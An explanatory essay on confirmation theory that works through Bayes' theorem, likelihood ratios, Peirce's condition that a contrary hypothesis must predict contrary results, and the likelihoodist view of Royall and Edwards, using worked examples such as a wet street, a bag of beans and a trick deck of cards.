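# When evidence supports a hypothesis, and whether a rival must predict something different

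## Fitting the evidence and being supported by it

Confirmation theory is the branch of philosophy of science that studies when an observation is evidence for a hypothesis, and how strong that evidence is. A hypothesis is a claim that may be true or false, such as "it rained last night". An observation fits a hypothesis when it is roughly what one would expect if the hypothesis were true. The same observation can fit several hypotheses that cannot all be true, so philosophers hold that support requires more than fit, but they disagree about what else it requires. This disagreement matters when several explanations fit the same facts, as in the current dispute over why some abilities of AI systems have appeared abruptly.

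If a street is wet in the morning, rain during the night would explain the water, and so would the city's street-washing cart. Someone who had thought only of rain might look out of the window and feel sure it had rained, although the street would look the same if the cart had washed it.

Rain and the cart are rivals, meaning incompatible hypotheses offered for the same observation. Because rain can fall on a night when the cart is out, "cart" here means that the cart came and no rain fell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* likewise requires that competing hypotheses concern the same subject and that no two of them can be true together.

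### The wet street in numbers

The prior of a hypothesis is its probability before we consider the evidence. Suppose that in this city, at this time of year, rain has a prior of 0.2 and the cart a prior of 0.1. The probability of a night with neither is then 0.7.

The likelihood of a hypothesis, written P(E|H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Either rain or the cart would almost certainly leave the street wet, so each has a likelihood of 0.95. On a night with neither, something else might still wet the street, such as a burst pipe or a neighbour with a hose, and 0.05 is a reasonable estimate of that probability.

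The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, but in ordinary English the word means the probability of the hypothesis itself. The two can differ greatly, and *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example using American mortality figures. Of about 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000, some 2.4 million died during the year, and 1.36 million of the dead were 75 or older. The hypothesis is that a person picked at random from the 275 million died in 2000, and the evidence is that the person was at least 75. The likelihood is 0.57, since 57 per cent of the deaths fell in that age group. But the probability that the person died, given the age, is only 0.082, because most of the 16.6 million people that old lived through the year.

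That last number, 0.082, is a posterior: the probability of a hypothesis once the evidence is in. Bayes' theorem is the rule that leads from prior and likelihood to posterior. It follows in two steps from the definition of conditional probability. By definition, P(H|E) is the probability that H and E are both true, divided by the probability of E. The probability that both are true is P(H) × P(E|H). Hence:

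P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

For the street, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.19, 0.095 and 0.035. They add up to 0.32, which is the overall probability of finding the street wet. Dividing each product by 0.32 gives the posteriors.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a wet street | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Cart | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.30 |
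| Neither | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.11 |

The probability of rain has risen from one in five to nearly three in five, so the wet street confirms rain. In this field, to "confirm" a hypothesis means to raise its probability by any amount, not to prove it. The wet street also confirms the cart hypothesis, which has tripled in probability but is still more likely false than true. One observation can confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other, as long as some other hypothesis loses the probability they gain.

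In this case, the probability of "neither" has fallen by about 0.59. Rain and the cart have gained that probability in a ratio of two to one, the same ratio they started with. No probability has moved from the cart to rain.

A second form of the theorem makes this plain. Write it out for two hypotheses, divide one equation by the other, and P(E) cancels:

P(H1|E) / P(H2|E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)]

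In this odds form, the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under H1 than under H2. Cancelling P(E) is useful in practice because it is often the hardest quantity to estimate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic points out.

For rain against the cart, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so looking out of the window leaves the odds at 2:1. For rain against "neither", the likelihood ratio is 19, so the odds of rain rise from 2:7 to 38:7.

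The wet street made rain a good deal more probable, even though the rival explanation, the cart, predicted it equally well. But someone who was unsure only whether rain or the cart had wet the street learned nothing from it.

### Against one rival, or against all of them

Part of the difficulty is that "support" can refer to two comparisons. We can compare the hypothesis that it rained with a particular rival, or with its negation, that it did not rain. Philosophers call this negation the catch-all because it covers the cart, the burst pipe and every other explanation that doesn't involve rain, including those nobody has thought of.

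The likelihood of the catch-all is the average of the likelihoods of the hypotheses inside it, weighted by their priors. The cart has an eighth of the 0.8 prior for "no rain" and "neither" has the other seven eighths, so the probability of a wet street without rain is 0.95 × 1/8 + 0.05 × 7/8, or about 0.16. The wet street is almost six times as probable given rain as given no rain. Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence*, part of an online textbook, likewise treats wet walkways as evidence of recent rain because they are more probable given rain than given no rain.

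The answer depends on how common the cart is, and this is easy to miss. Move to a city that washes its streets most nights, and let the priors be 0.2 for rain, 0.7 for the cart and 0.1 for neither. Every likelihood in the table stays the same. The probability of a wet street without rain is now about 0.84, and the wet street lifts rain only from 0.20 to 0.22. If the cart came on every night without rain, the lift would be exactly zero. A rival that predicts the evidence equally well therefore does not cancel the support for a hypothesis merely by existing. It weakens that support in proportion to how plausible it was to begin with. (All this assumes that someone can put a number on "neither", which is much harder for a scientific theory than for a street.)

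The two comparisons can also differ in the other direction, when evidence favors a hypothesis over one rival but makes it less probable overall. In another example from Skillful Reasoning, the car keys are missing from the table, and there are three explanations: the owner misplaced them, a relative borrowed them, or a thief took them. The owner then sees the car in the driveway. The probability of this is 1 if the keys are merely misplaced, 0.25 if a relative borrowed them, and very low if a thief took them. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* puts the last probability at 0.01, and the priors for borrowing and theft at 0.4 and 0.2. The likelihood ratio of borrowing to theft is 25, so the odds between them rise from 2 to 1 to 50 to 1. But if misplacement takes the remaining prior of 0.4, the probability of borrowing falls from 0.4 to about 0.2, because the car's presence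 mostly supports misplacement.

The wet street raises the probability of rain but doesn't favour rain over the cart. The parked car favours borrowing over theft, even though it lowers the probability of borrowing. Anyone who reports that evidence "supports" a hypothesis has to say which of these relations they mean.

A hypothesis can even become less probable when its prediction comes true. Skillful Reasoning's *Surprising Implications of Bayesianism* gives an example in which two hypotheses each start with a probability of 0.50, and one gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.9. If the event happens, the first hypothesis drops to about 0.47, even though it predicted the event well by everyday standards. If the event had not happened, the first hypothesis would have risen to two thirds, because the failure would have counted more heavily against its rival.

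A hypothesis can also become more or less probable without making a prediction. In another example from Skillful Reasoning, a detective is considering accident, suicide and murder as explanations of a businessman's death, and learns that the man had recently signed a will leaving everything to his niece. The accident hypothesis gives no reason to expect either such a will or its absence. It still becomes less probable, because a man planning suicide might want to provide for his niece, and a niece who stood to inherit might have a motive for murder.

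These cases show why the likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence better than either the likelihood alone or the rise in probability. The likelihood alone leaves out the rival hypotheses. The rise in probability depends too much on the starting point. As Skillful Reasoning observes, someone who is already 95 per cent sure can gain only five percentage points, even from conclusive evidence.

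### Three answers about the wet street

Philosophers and statisticians now answer the question of whether the wet street supports rain in three main ways. Likelihoodists hold that evidence only ever favours one hypothesis over another, so the wet street favours rain over "neither", does not favour it over the cart, and has no bearing on rain taken by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* lists Edwards and Royall as prominent likelihoodists. Bayesians who compare a hypothesis with its own negation answer yes, because the street was more likely to be wet if it rained than if it did not. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, asks whether the hypothesis passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. A glance at the street was not such a test, because it could not have revealed that the cart, rather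 than rain, had wet the street.

All sides in this dispute accept the arithmetic. The likelihoodist and the Bayesian disagree about which comparison counts as evidence and whether priors have any place in it. Mayo is concerned with a different quantity, severity, which measures how well a test has probed a claim rather than how probable the claim is. On her view, a posterior of 0.59 for rain would not measure how hard anyone had looked for evidence that it did not rain.

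### Rivals and foils

The contrasts so far have all been between hypotheses. Explanations also involve contrasts between outcomes. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both are often phrased with "rather than".

*Explanation's Many Contrasts* uses a question that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen posed in 1980, "Why did Adam eat the apple?", to show that a request for an explanation is ambiguous until the asker makes the contrast explicit. The asker may want to know why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, or why he ate it rather than a pear lying next to it. Hunger would explain the first but not the second. Throwing the apple away and eating the pear are foils, which are outcomes that did not happen and that the asker contrasts with the one that did. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the asker has in mind.

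A rival is another explanation that might be true, such as "the cart came" instead of "it rained". A foil is an outcome that did not happen, such as a dry street when the street is wet, and the people arguing about the explanation usually agree that it did not happen.

The choice of foil can determine which rivals are worth considering. Rain and the cart could each explain why the street is wet rather than dry. But if the question is why this street is wet rather than the next one, which the cart does not serve, the cart still explains the difference and rain does not, because rain would have fallen on both.

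Changing the foil adds a new observation, that the next street is dry, which rain and the cart do not predict equally. Suppose that, given that this street is wet, the probability that the next one is dry is 0.05 if it rained, and 0.95 if the cart came or the cause was something else. The likelihood ratio of rain to the cart is then 1 to 19. Their odds move from 2 to 1 in favour of rain to 19 to 2 in favour of the cart, and the probability of rain drops from 0.59 to 0.07, well below the 0.2 it had before anyone looked outside. If the next street had also been wet, the probability of rain would have risen to about 0.97.

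## Peirce's condition: the contrary hypothesis must lead to contrary results

The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce, in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), argued that we adopt a hypothesis both because it explains what we see and because "the contrary hypothesis would probably lead to results contrary to those observed". On this second condition, a wet street is a reason to believe it rained only if the street would probably have been dry without rain.

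The paper appeared in the *Popular Science Monthly* in August 1878 as the last of six articles on the logic of science. Peirce divided reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a general rule to a case. Induction goes from a sample to the whole class. Hypothesis, which he later called "abduction", goes from an effect to its cause.

### From a syllogism to a bag of beans

Peirce derives the condition from a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. He calls the premises the rule and the case, and the conclusion the result:

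- Rule: all men are mortal.
- Case: Enoch was a man, and so was Elijah.
- Result: both of them were mortal.

In the Bible, Enoch and Elijah do not die, so a reader might want to deny the result. That reader must then reject one of the premises, either keeping the rule and concluding that Enoch and Elijah were not men, or keeping the case and concluding that some men are not mortal. Both inverted arguments are valid deductions.

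Peirce then weakens "all" to "most":

- Rule: most of the beans in this bag are white.
- Case: this handful came from this bag.
- Result: probably, most of this handful is white.

Suppose few beans in the handful are white. If we are sure of the rule, we conclude that the handful probably came from another bag, which is an inference to a cause. If we are sure of the case, perhaps because we watched someone take the beans out, we conclude that few of the beans in the bag are white, which is an induction.

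The condition follows from the first of these conclusions. We think the beans came from another bag because a handful from this one would probably have been mostly white. Likewise, we draw the induction partly because "a different rule would probably have led to" a different sample.

The bean example is easier than most real cases. We conclude only that the beans did not come from this bag. The contrary hypothesis, that they did, is definite, and since we know what is in the bag, we know what results it would have led to. A scientist usually has a definite hypothesis and an open-ended contrary, like someone who suspects a particular bag and has never looked into the others.

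### Peirce's two reservations

Right after stating this condition and the parallel one, Peirce warns that the advantage of looking at the matter in this way "might easily be overrated". Making a hypothesis puts something into a class, as when we take a stranger for the governor, whereas inverting a syllogism only takes something out of one. In his example, someone who denies that Enoch and Elijah were mortal might boldly suppose that they were gods, but the inverted syllogism supports only the timid conclusion that they were not men.

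His other reservation concerns validity. If a premise guarantees a conclusion and the conclusion is false, the premise must be false too. But if the premise only makes the conclusion probable, a false conclusion does not necessarily make the premise improbable.

Peirce gives no figures for this, but we can add some to the bag example. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that the handful came from this bag, which yields a mostly white handful 95 per cent of the time. The other bags yield one half the time. We open the hand and few of the beans are white. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.0495, for this bag, and 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, for another bag. The probability that the beans came from another bag has risen from 0.01 to about 0.09. The contrary hypothesis, that they came from this bag, would very probably have led to a different handful, as the condition requires, but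 it is still about ten times as probable as the hypothesis that they came from another bag.

Peirce thought the inversion held only if "probable" meant different things in the premise and the conclusion. In the premise, it describes how often a result follows. In the conclusion, it describes how far we can trust the method of reasoning, because Peirce refused to assign probabilities to hypotheses themselves.

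### A torn sheet, a canopy and a gas

An anonymous note is written on a torn piece of paper, and one man is suspected of writing it. His desk, to which only he has had access, contains another piece whose torn edge fits the first in all its irregularities. Peirce thinks it fair to infer that the man wrote the note, because two torn pieces are extremely unlikely to fit by accident.

The rival hypothesis here is accident, which would almost certainly have led to edges that did not match. But the match by itself shows only that the two pieces were once a single sheet. If someone else had torn the sheet from the man's desk and written on it, the edges would match just as well, so the fact about access is also needed to exclude that possibility. Even given both facts, the man may have torn the sheet himself and given half of it to the real author. Peirce saw this weakness in the argument, and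 he calls the inference from the shape of the paper to its ownership "a bolder and more perilous step" than an induction.

In another example, Peirce landed at a seaport in a Turkish province and met a man riding under a canopy held by four horsemen. He inferred that the man was the governor, because he could think of nobody else who would be honoured so greatly. The contrary hypothesis, that the rider was someone else, leads to a contrary result only if nobody else in the province rode under a canopy, and Peirce did not know whether that was true. His confidence depended on which rival hypotheses he thought of, but a visiting prince would have weakened the inference whether or not he had thought of one.

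Peirce's scientific example is the kinetic theory of gases. In this theory, a gas consists of tiny particles in rapid motion, which create pressure by hitting the walls of their container. This explains Boyle's law, that doubling the pressure on a gas halves its volume, because particles in a smaller space hit the walls more often. When Daniel Bernoulli proposed the theory in 1738, Boyle's law was the only evidence he had for it, and Peirce thought that scientists had "deservedly neglected" the theory.

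By 1878 the kinetic theory of gases had much better support, partly from an experiment in which a rival hypothesis failed. If repulsion between particles kept a gas from collapsing, the gas should warm slightly when it expands without doing work, because the repulsion would speed the particles up as they moved apart. Instead, a very small amount of heat disappears. Peirce concluded that the particles attract one another slightly, so repulsion could not be what keeps the gas from collapsing. He knew of only two kinds of force, one due to the position of bodies and one due to their motion, so he inferred that motion was responsible. This argument by elimination works only if there are no other kinds of force, and Peirce admitted that there was little direct evidence that the mechanics of visible bodies also holds for molecules.

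The kinetic theory had also come to explain many other kinds of fact. Coko's *Hypothesis and Consilience* places Peirce among the nineteenth-century philosophers who argued that if a hypothesis accounts for several different classes of fact, it would be an odd coincidence for it to be false. This argument applies Peirce's condition to a whole body of facts instead of a single observation.

### Three rules for a fair test

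Peirce gives three rules for testing a hypothesis:

1. Put the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that are to test it.
2. Choose the points of comparison at random, and do not pick the kind of prediction for which the hypothesis is already known to succeed.
3. Record the failures as honestly as the successes.

Peirce had in mind the comparative mythologists of his day, who collected resemblances between the careers of legendary heroes and the movements of the sun, and inferred that the heroes stood for the sun. He objected that any two things resemble each other as much as any other two if we allow far-fetched resemblances. A satirist had already used the same method to argue that Napoleon was the sun.

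Two months earlier, in the previous article of the series, Peirce had shown how easy such agreements are to find. He took the ages at death of the first five poets in a biographical dictionary: 48, 70, 84, 48 and 45. In every case, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of one when divided by three. So does the first digit raised to the power of the second. Five agreements in a row would be impressive if somebody had predicted either pattern, but Peirce found both by looking through the numbers, and there is no end to the patterns one can look for.

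Each rule prevents a way of getting favorable results that would have occurred even if the contrary hypothesis were true. Someone who searches the data first will find some agreement in any data. Someone who tests only the predictions known to succeed is sure of the results in advance, and someone who drops the failures will be left with only successes whatever happens.

Peirce returned to the first rule in *MS 473-474* (1903), the manuscript of a public lecture. He grants that anyone with a new hypothesis should compare it with the known facts, but says that agreement proves "nothing but the ingenuity" that went into fitting the hypothesis to those facts.

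### The bare negation or a named rival

In Peirce's sentence, "the contrary hypothesis" could mean either the catch-all, that the hypothesis is false, or a particular rival. In traditional logic, two contraries cannot both be true but can both be false, like "all the beans are white" and "none of the beans are white". Strictly, then, the phrase refers to a rival. But in the bean argument the contrary is the denial of the conclusion, since the handful came either from this bag or from another. In the torn-paper example the contrary is accident, and in the gas example it is repulsion.

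Peirce's later wording favours reading the contrary hypothesis as the negation of the original. Mayo (2013), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis (Part I)*, quotes a passage in which he tells the investigator to test consequences of a hypothesis that would be "very unlikely or surprising in case the hypothesis were not true". She takes it as an early statement of her own requirement that a test be severe. In another passage she quotes, Peirce measures the strength of a successful prediction by how far it runs counter to what we would have expected "without the hypothesis". This comparison is slightly different, because what we expected before thinking of a hypothesis may differ from what we would expect if we knew it to be false.

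The two readings give different results for the wet street if the street-washing cart seldom comes. Without rain, the street would probably have been dry, so the observation meets the condition when the contrary hypothesis is that it did not rain. It fails the condition when the contrary hypothesis is that the cart came, because the cart would have left the street just as wet. Where the cart comes most nights, the street would probably have been wet even without rain, so the observation fails the condition on both readings. But the wet street made rain slightly more probable there too, so either that small rise is not support or Peirce's condition is too strict.

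### The surprising fact

In a 1903 lecture at Harvard, Peirce gave the form of abduction that philosophers now usually quote. We observe a surprising fact. If a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be "a matter of course". So there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

This version doesn't mention the contrary hypothesis, but the word "surprising" partly makes up for the omission. If a fact is surprising, its overall probability was low. That probability is the average of the fact's likelihood given the hypothesis and its likelihood given the negation, weighted by the priors of the hypothesis and the negation. When the average is 0.1 and the likelihood given the hypothesis is 0.95, the likelihood given the negation must be below 0.1. So if the contrary hypothesis is simply the negation, a surprising fact that the hypothesis makes a matter of course always meets Peirce's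 condition.

The fact that an observation is surprising gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to a specific rival that also explains it. In a dry summer a wet street is surprising, and either rain or the cart would make it a matter of course, so by Peirce's schema there is reason to suspect both. Bellucci and Pietarinen (2020), in *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction*, illustrate his earliest account of this kind of inference, from 1865, with an animal that has horns, a beard and cloven hooves and chews the cud. We infer that it is a goat because goats have all these features, but Siberian ibexes have them too.

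The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts a more general objection, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made in 1958. Infinitely many hypotheses may account for any given fact, so a rule that admits all of them is not much use for choosing which to test. Igor Douven, who wrote the entry, replies that a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily. If "a matter of course" means a satisfactory explanation, perhaps only a handful of hypotheses qualify. But even a handful would include rivals, and Douven notes that Peirce's writings on abduction contain no notion of a best explanation for choosing among them.

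Peirce's schema for abduction does not have to rule out rival hypotheses, because its conclusion commits us to little. In a letter of 1905, quoted by Bellucci and Pietarinen, he proposed phrasing the conclusion as "It is to be inquired whether A is not true". Abduction raises a question, deduction works out what else would follow from the hypothesis, and induction, in Peirce's later sense, tests those consequences. His 1878 sentence was about adopting a hypothesis. In the later scheme, adoption comes after testing, and it was at the testing stage that he asked for predictions that would be surprising if the hypothesis were false.

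Peirce also came to regret how he had reached the condition. Isaac Levi's *Beware of Syllogism* (2004) discusses a 1902 note in which Peirce wrote that in his early work on hypotheses he had been "too much taken up in considering syllogistic forms" and had confused two different kinds of reasoning. In the lecture manuscript *MS 475-476* (1903), he judged the 1878 paper less harshly. He thought it had properly distinguished the three kinds of inference, and he blamed the confusion on an 1883 paper. But he no longer used the syllogism to introduce the three kinds, because he now thought most people learned little about their real nature from it. The condition itself does not need the syllogism, so none of this counts against it.

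### Must the contrary make the evidence improbable?

Joel Ballivian criticizes the condition more directly in a 2015 blog post, *Probability, Abduction, and Peirce's Contrary Results Condition*. He takes the contrary to be simply the negation of the hypothesis, and reads Peirce as requiring that the evidence be very unlikely if the hypothesis is false. He argues that meeting this requirement is neither sufficient nor necessary to make a hypothesis more probable than not. It is not sufficient because the prior probability also matters, as the example of the handful of beans showed.

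Peirce's condition is not necessary either, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hypothesis H has a prior probability of 0.5, and the evidence E has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if H is false. E would then probably have occurred even if H were false, so Peirce's condition fails. Yet observing E raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. Ballivian's point is that support depends only on how the two likelihoods compare, not on whether one of them is low.

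Other likelihoods, with the same even priors, bear him out:

| P(E\|H) | P(E\|not H) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 15 | 0.94 |

The top two rows give the same posterior, although the evidence is ten times less probable in the second. In the third row, the contrary hypothesis would very probably have led to a different result, but H becomes less probable because a different result was even more likely under H. Peirce would not count that row as a success, since he also required the hypothesis to explain the facts.

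I think Ballivian is right about the condition as a general rule, but his argument does not apply to the later schema, even though he uses that schema's terms to set up the problem. He first assumes that E is surprising, with an overall probability well below 0.5. But with even priors and likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.6, E has an overall probability of 0.75, so it is not surprising. Whenever E is surprising and H makes it probable, the negation of H must make it improbable.

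The condition is also more plausible as a requirement on strong evidence than on all evidence. Raising the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step takes a likelihood ratio of 9. Since a likelihood cannot exceed 1, the evidence must have a probability of at most 1/9 if H is false. Peirce was writing about when to adopt a hypothesis, and few people would adopt one because its probability had risen from 0.5 to 0.6.

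Weak evidence can accumulate. Suppose there are six observations like the one in the top row, each independent of the others once we know whether H is true. Their combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the sixth power, about 11, which raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.92. None of the six meets Peirce's condition alone. But the probability of getting all six if H is false is 0.6 to the sixth power, which is less than 0.05, so the whole set meets it easily.

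## The view that evidence only favours one hypothesis over another

Ballivian compared two likelihoods to work out how probable a hypothesis had become. Likelihoodists make the same comparison but do not use it to calculate a probability, because they think evidence has no bearing on a hypothesis taken alone.

The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the principle behind this view, the law of likelihood, in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965). The geneticist and statistician A. W. F. Edwards built a theory of inference around it in *Likelihood* (1972), the biostatistician Richard Royall defended it in *Statistical Evidence* (1997), and the philosopher Elliott Sober has used it to analyse arguments in evolutionary biology and physics. The approach is still taught. In *Theory of Statistical Inference*, a lecture course at the University of Toronto, Evans (2026) presents "pure likelihood inference"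 through the books by Edwards and Royall.

### The law of likelihood

An observation E favours H1 over H2 if and only if

P(E|H1) > P(E|H2)

Royall adds that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly E favours H1. Someone can accept the inequality without accepting this claim.

Suppose a coin lands heads twice in ten tosses. If its chance of heads is θ, the probability of this result is 45θ²(1 − θ)⁸, because there are 45 ways to place two heads among ten tosses. The probability is 0.302 if θ is 0.2 and 0.044 if the coin is fair, so the result favours a chance of 0.2 over a fair coin by a ratio of 6.9. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (Vieland, 2016) uses the same data and gives a ratio of 4.4 for a chance of 0.1 over a fair coin.

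The 45 appears in both likelihoods, so it cancels in their ratio. Edwards therefore defined the likelihood of a hypothesis as any quantity proportional to P(E|H), with an arbitrary constant. On his definition, only ratios of likelihoods have meaning, because anyone could double a single likelihood by choosing another constant.

Suppose the experimenter had instead planned to toss until the second head appeared, and it appeared on the tenth toss. The probability of that is 9θ²(1 − θ)⁸, which is a fifth of the earlier figure whatever θ is, so the ratio of the probabilities under any two values of θ stays the same. A likelihoodist therefore treats the two experiments as the same evidence about the coin, which is controversial. Common frequentist methods judge a procedure by how often it would mislead in repeated use. They can treat the two experiments differently because the two plans differ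 in which other results could have occurred.

### Royall's three questions

Royall thought much of the dispute about evidence came from treating three questions as one: how to interpret an observation as evidence about two hypotheses, what to believe after making the observation, and what to do.

A medical test shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a test comes back positive for 90 per cent of people who have a rare disease and 3 per cent of people who don't, and one person in a thousand has the disease. If a patient tests positive, the result is evidence that she has the disease, because it is 30 times as probable if she has it as if she doesn't. But she probably doesn't have it, because the posterior probability that she does is only about 3 per cent. Her doctor might still start treatment if the disease is deadly and the treatment mild.

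These answers don't conflict. The prior affects what to believe, and the costs of treatment affect what to do, but neither changes the ratio of 30. In a passage that Mayo quotes in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), Royall called it "simply and unequivocally wrong" to read the positive result as evidence that the patient is healthy on the grounds that she probably is.

Keeping priors out of the question of evidence is attractive because two scientists with very different priors can agree on a likelihood ratio. Royall complained that any measure based on the change in a hypothesis's probability depends on priors that are "generally unknown and/or personal".

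*Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism*, a draft paper sympathetic to the law, points out that likelihoods can be personal too. The meaning of "This coin's chance of heads is one half, and the tosses are independent" is enough to fix the probability of every sequence of tosses, but the meaning of "This coin is evenly weighted" is not, because a machine might be tossing the coin so that it lands heads every time. Most scientific hypotheses are like the claim about weight in that they yield likelihoods only when combined with background beliefs. Those beliefs are usually more widely shared than priors, so likelihoods do have an advantage in objectivity, though it is a matter of degree.

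### Why the evidence needs a rival

The main argument for this view starts from the fact that improbable things happen all the time. Suppose Ann wins a lottery with ten million tickets. If the draw was fair, her chance of winning was one in ten million. If an outcome counted against any hypothesis that made it very improbable, Ann's win would be powerful evidence that the draw was rigged, and so would anybody else's. Since someone had to win, we would have to conclude that every large lottery is rigged.

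Ann's win is improbable if the draw was fair, but that could count against a fair draw only in comparison with a rival hypothesis that makes her win more probable, for instance that her brother ran the lottery and fixed it for her.

An outcome can favour a hypothesis that made it improbable, if the rival hypothesis made it even less probable. A handful with few white beans had a probability of 0.05 if it came from Peirce's bag of mostly white beans. If the probability of drawing such a handful from the only other bag in the shop is 0.01, the handful favours Peirce's bag by five to one.

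Likelihoodists require the rival to be a particular hypothesis, rather than just "H is false", because "H is false" usually has no definite likelihood. Vieland illustrates the difficulty with the hypothesis that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.2. The probability of two heads in ten tosses is 0.19 if the chance is 0.1 and 0.30 if it is 0.2. The probability on "0.1 or 0.2" lies somewhere between, and calculating it requires knowing how probable each value was beforehand. Statisticians call a hypothesis simple if it gives every possible outcome a definite probability, and composite if, like this one, it does not. Edwards admitted only simple hypotheses, and handled a composite one by taking its members one at a time.

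"The coin is not fair" is a harder case than "0.1 or 0.2" because it has infinitely many members, and the negation of a scientific theory is harder still. One of Sober's examples is the eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions measured how much the sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted about twice the bending that a Newtonian calculation gave, so the measurement could favour one over the other. "Einstein's theory is false" predicts no particular amount of bending, because it includes theories that nobody has written down.

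Some negations have perfectly good likelihoods. For example, a laboratory can find out how often its test comes back positive in people without the disease by testing a large number of them. Likelihoodists object to priors that have no such basis, and their objection is strongest when the hypothesis is a general theory.

Under the law of likelihood, the wet street does not favour rain over the cart. Whether it favours rain over no rain depends on how often the cart comes. A likelihoodist can use the cart's timetable if the city publishes one. Without a timetable, the question has no answer, which may frustrate someone who only wanted to know if it had rained. Royall would reply that this person is asking what to believe, and should not expect to settle that from the wet street alone.

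### The deck made of one card

Royall himself gave the example that critics most often use against the law. Someone shuffles what looks like an ordinary deck and turns over the top card, which is the ace of diamonds. The probability of this is 1/52 if the deck is ordinary and 1 if it is a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds. So the card favours the trick deck over the ordinary one by a factor of 52, well above the 6.9 that the coin produced. Any other card would favour a deck of 52 copies of that card over an ordinary deck by the same factor.

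The lottery example raises the same problem. Ann's win favours "fixed for Ann" over a fair draw by ten million to one, and if someone else had won, the result would have favoured "fixed for that person" just as strongly. The law of likelihood doesn't count the improbability of the result alone as evidence against a fair draw, but it does allow the result to favour a conspiracy theory designed around the winner.

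Royall accepted that the card is strong evidence for the ace-of-diamonds deck over the ordinary deck. In his view, anyone who still believes the deck is ordinary does so because they had good reason to believe it beforehand. An example supports his view. Suppose the ordinary deck has a prior probability of 0.948 and each of the 52 possible trick decks has a prior probability of 0.001.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the ace of diamonds | Posterior |
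|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deck | 0.948 | 1/52 | 0.948 |
| 52 aces of diamonds | 0.001 | 1 | 0.052 |
| The other 51 trick decks together | 0.051 | 0 | 0 |

The ace-of-diamonds deck has become 52 times as probable, while the probability of the ordinary deck is unchanged. All the added probability came from the other trick decks, which the card ruled out. The worry that the law makes any card evidence of trickery is therefore mistaken on these priors, because the hypothesis of "some trick deck or other" gave the ace of diamonds the same probability, 1/52, as the ordinary deck did. The factor of 52 applies only to the ace-of-diamonds deck. If we put the card back, reshuffle and turn up the ace of diamonds again, the probability of that deck rises to 0.74.

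But this defence needs a prior for each trick deck, and the law was supposed to do without priors. Mayo points out that a likelihood ratio is the same whether someone named the rival before the draw or made it up afterwards to fit the card. She thinks an account of evidence should itself reflect this difference instead of leaving it to people's prior opinions, which may be biased.

If an investigator names the ace-of-diamonds deck as the rival before drawing a card, and the deck is in fact ordinary, the chance of a misleading likelihood ratio of 52 is 1 in 52. If the investigator instead picks the rival to match the card after seeing it, a misleading ratio of 52 is certain. More generally, when a hypothesis is true, the probability of a ratio of k or more in favour of a rival fixed in advance is at most 1/k, because the average value of that ratio is at most 1.

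Another defence restricts the law to hypotheses within a single statistical model. In a comment on Mayo's post, Michael Lew argues that "what happened had to happen" does not belong to the same model as ordinary hypotheses, so we can't compare their likelihoods. Another commenter asks what stops us from widening the model to include both. Nothing does in the card example, at least, because the ordinary deck and the 52 trick decks are 53 hypotheses about what is in the deck, and each gives a definite probability to every card.

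Counterexamples led some early supporters to abandon the view. *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’* (2015) recounts that the statistician Allan Birnbaum withdrew his support for the likelihood approach after considering a case in which it seemed always to lead to the wrong conclusion. Hacking discussed a variant of that case in his 1972 review of Edwards's book and announced that he too had changed his mind.

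The deck also shows why a ratio isn't enough to decide what to believe. A person who always believed the hypothesis with the highest likelihood would believe in a different trick deck after every shuffle. Gandenberger (2014), in *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, argues more generally that no rule based on likelihoods alone meets even minimal requirements for deciding which hypotheses to commit to. He finds the law compelling as an account of evidence, but disputes the further claim that science could rely on likelihoods alone. Royall's separation of the questions already gives some reason to doubt that claim.

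### The ace of spades and the black card

The philosopher Branden Fitelson has a different card example. Someone draws a card from a well-shuffled ordinary deck and reports that it is a spade. One hypothesis is that the card is the ace of spades, and another is that it is black. The probability that the card is a spade is 1 on the first hypothesis and 1/2 on the second, so by the law, the report favours "ace of spades" over "black" by a factor of two. This is an odd result, because the report proves that the card is black and leaves only a 1/13 chance that it is the ace of spades.

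The usual reply is that the two hypotheses are not rivals, because the ace of spades is a black card. The talk abstract *New Responses to Some Purported Counterexamples to Likelihoodist Principles* argues that restricting the law to mutually exclusive hypotheses deals with Fitelson's example and one from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum.

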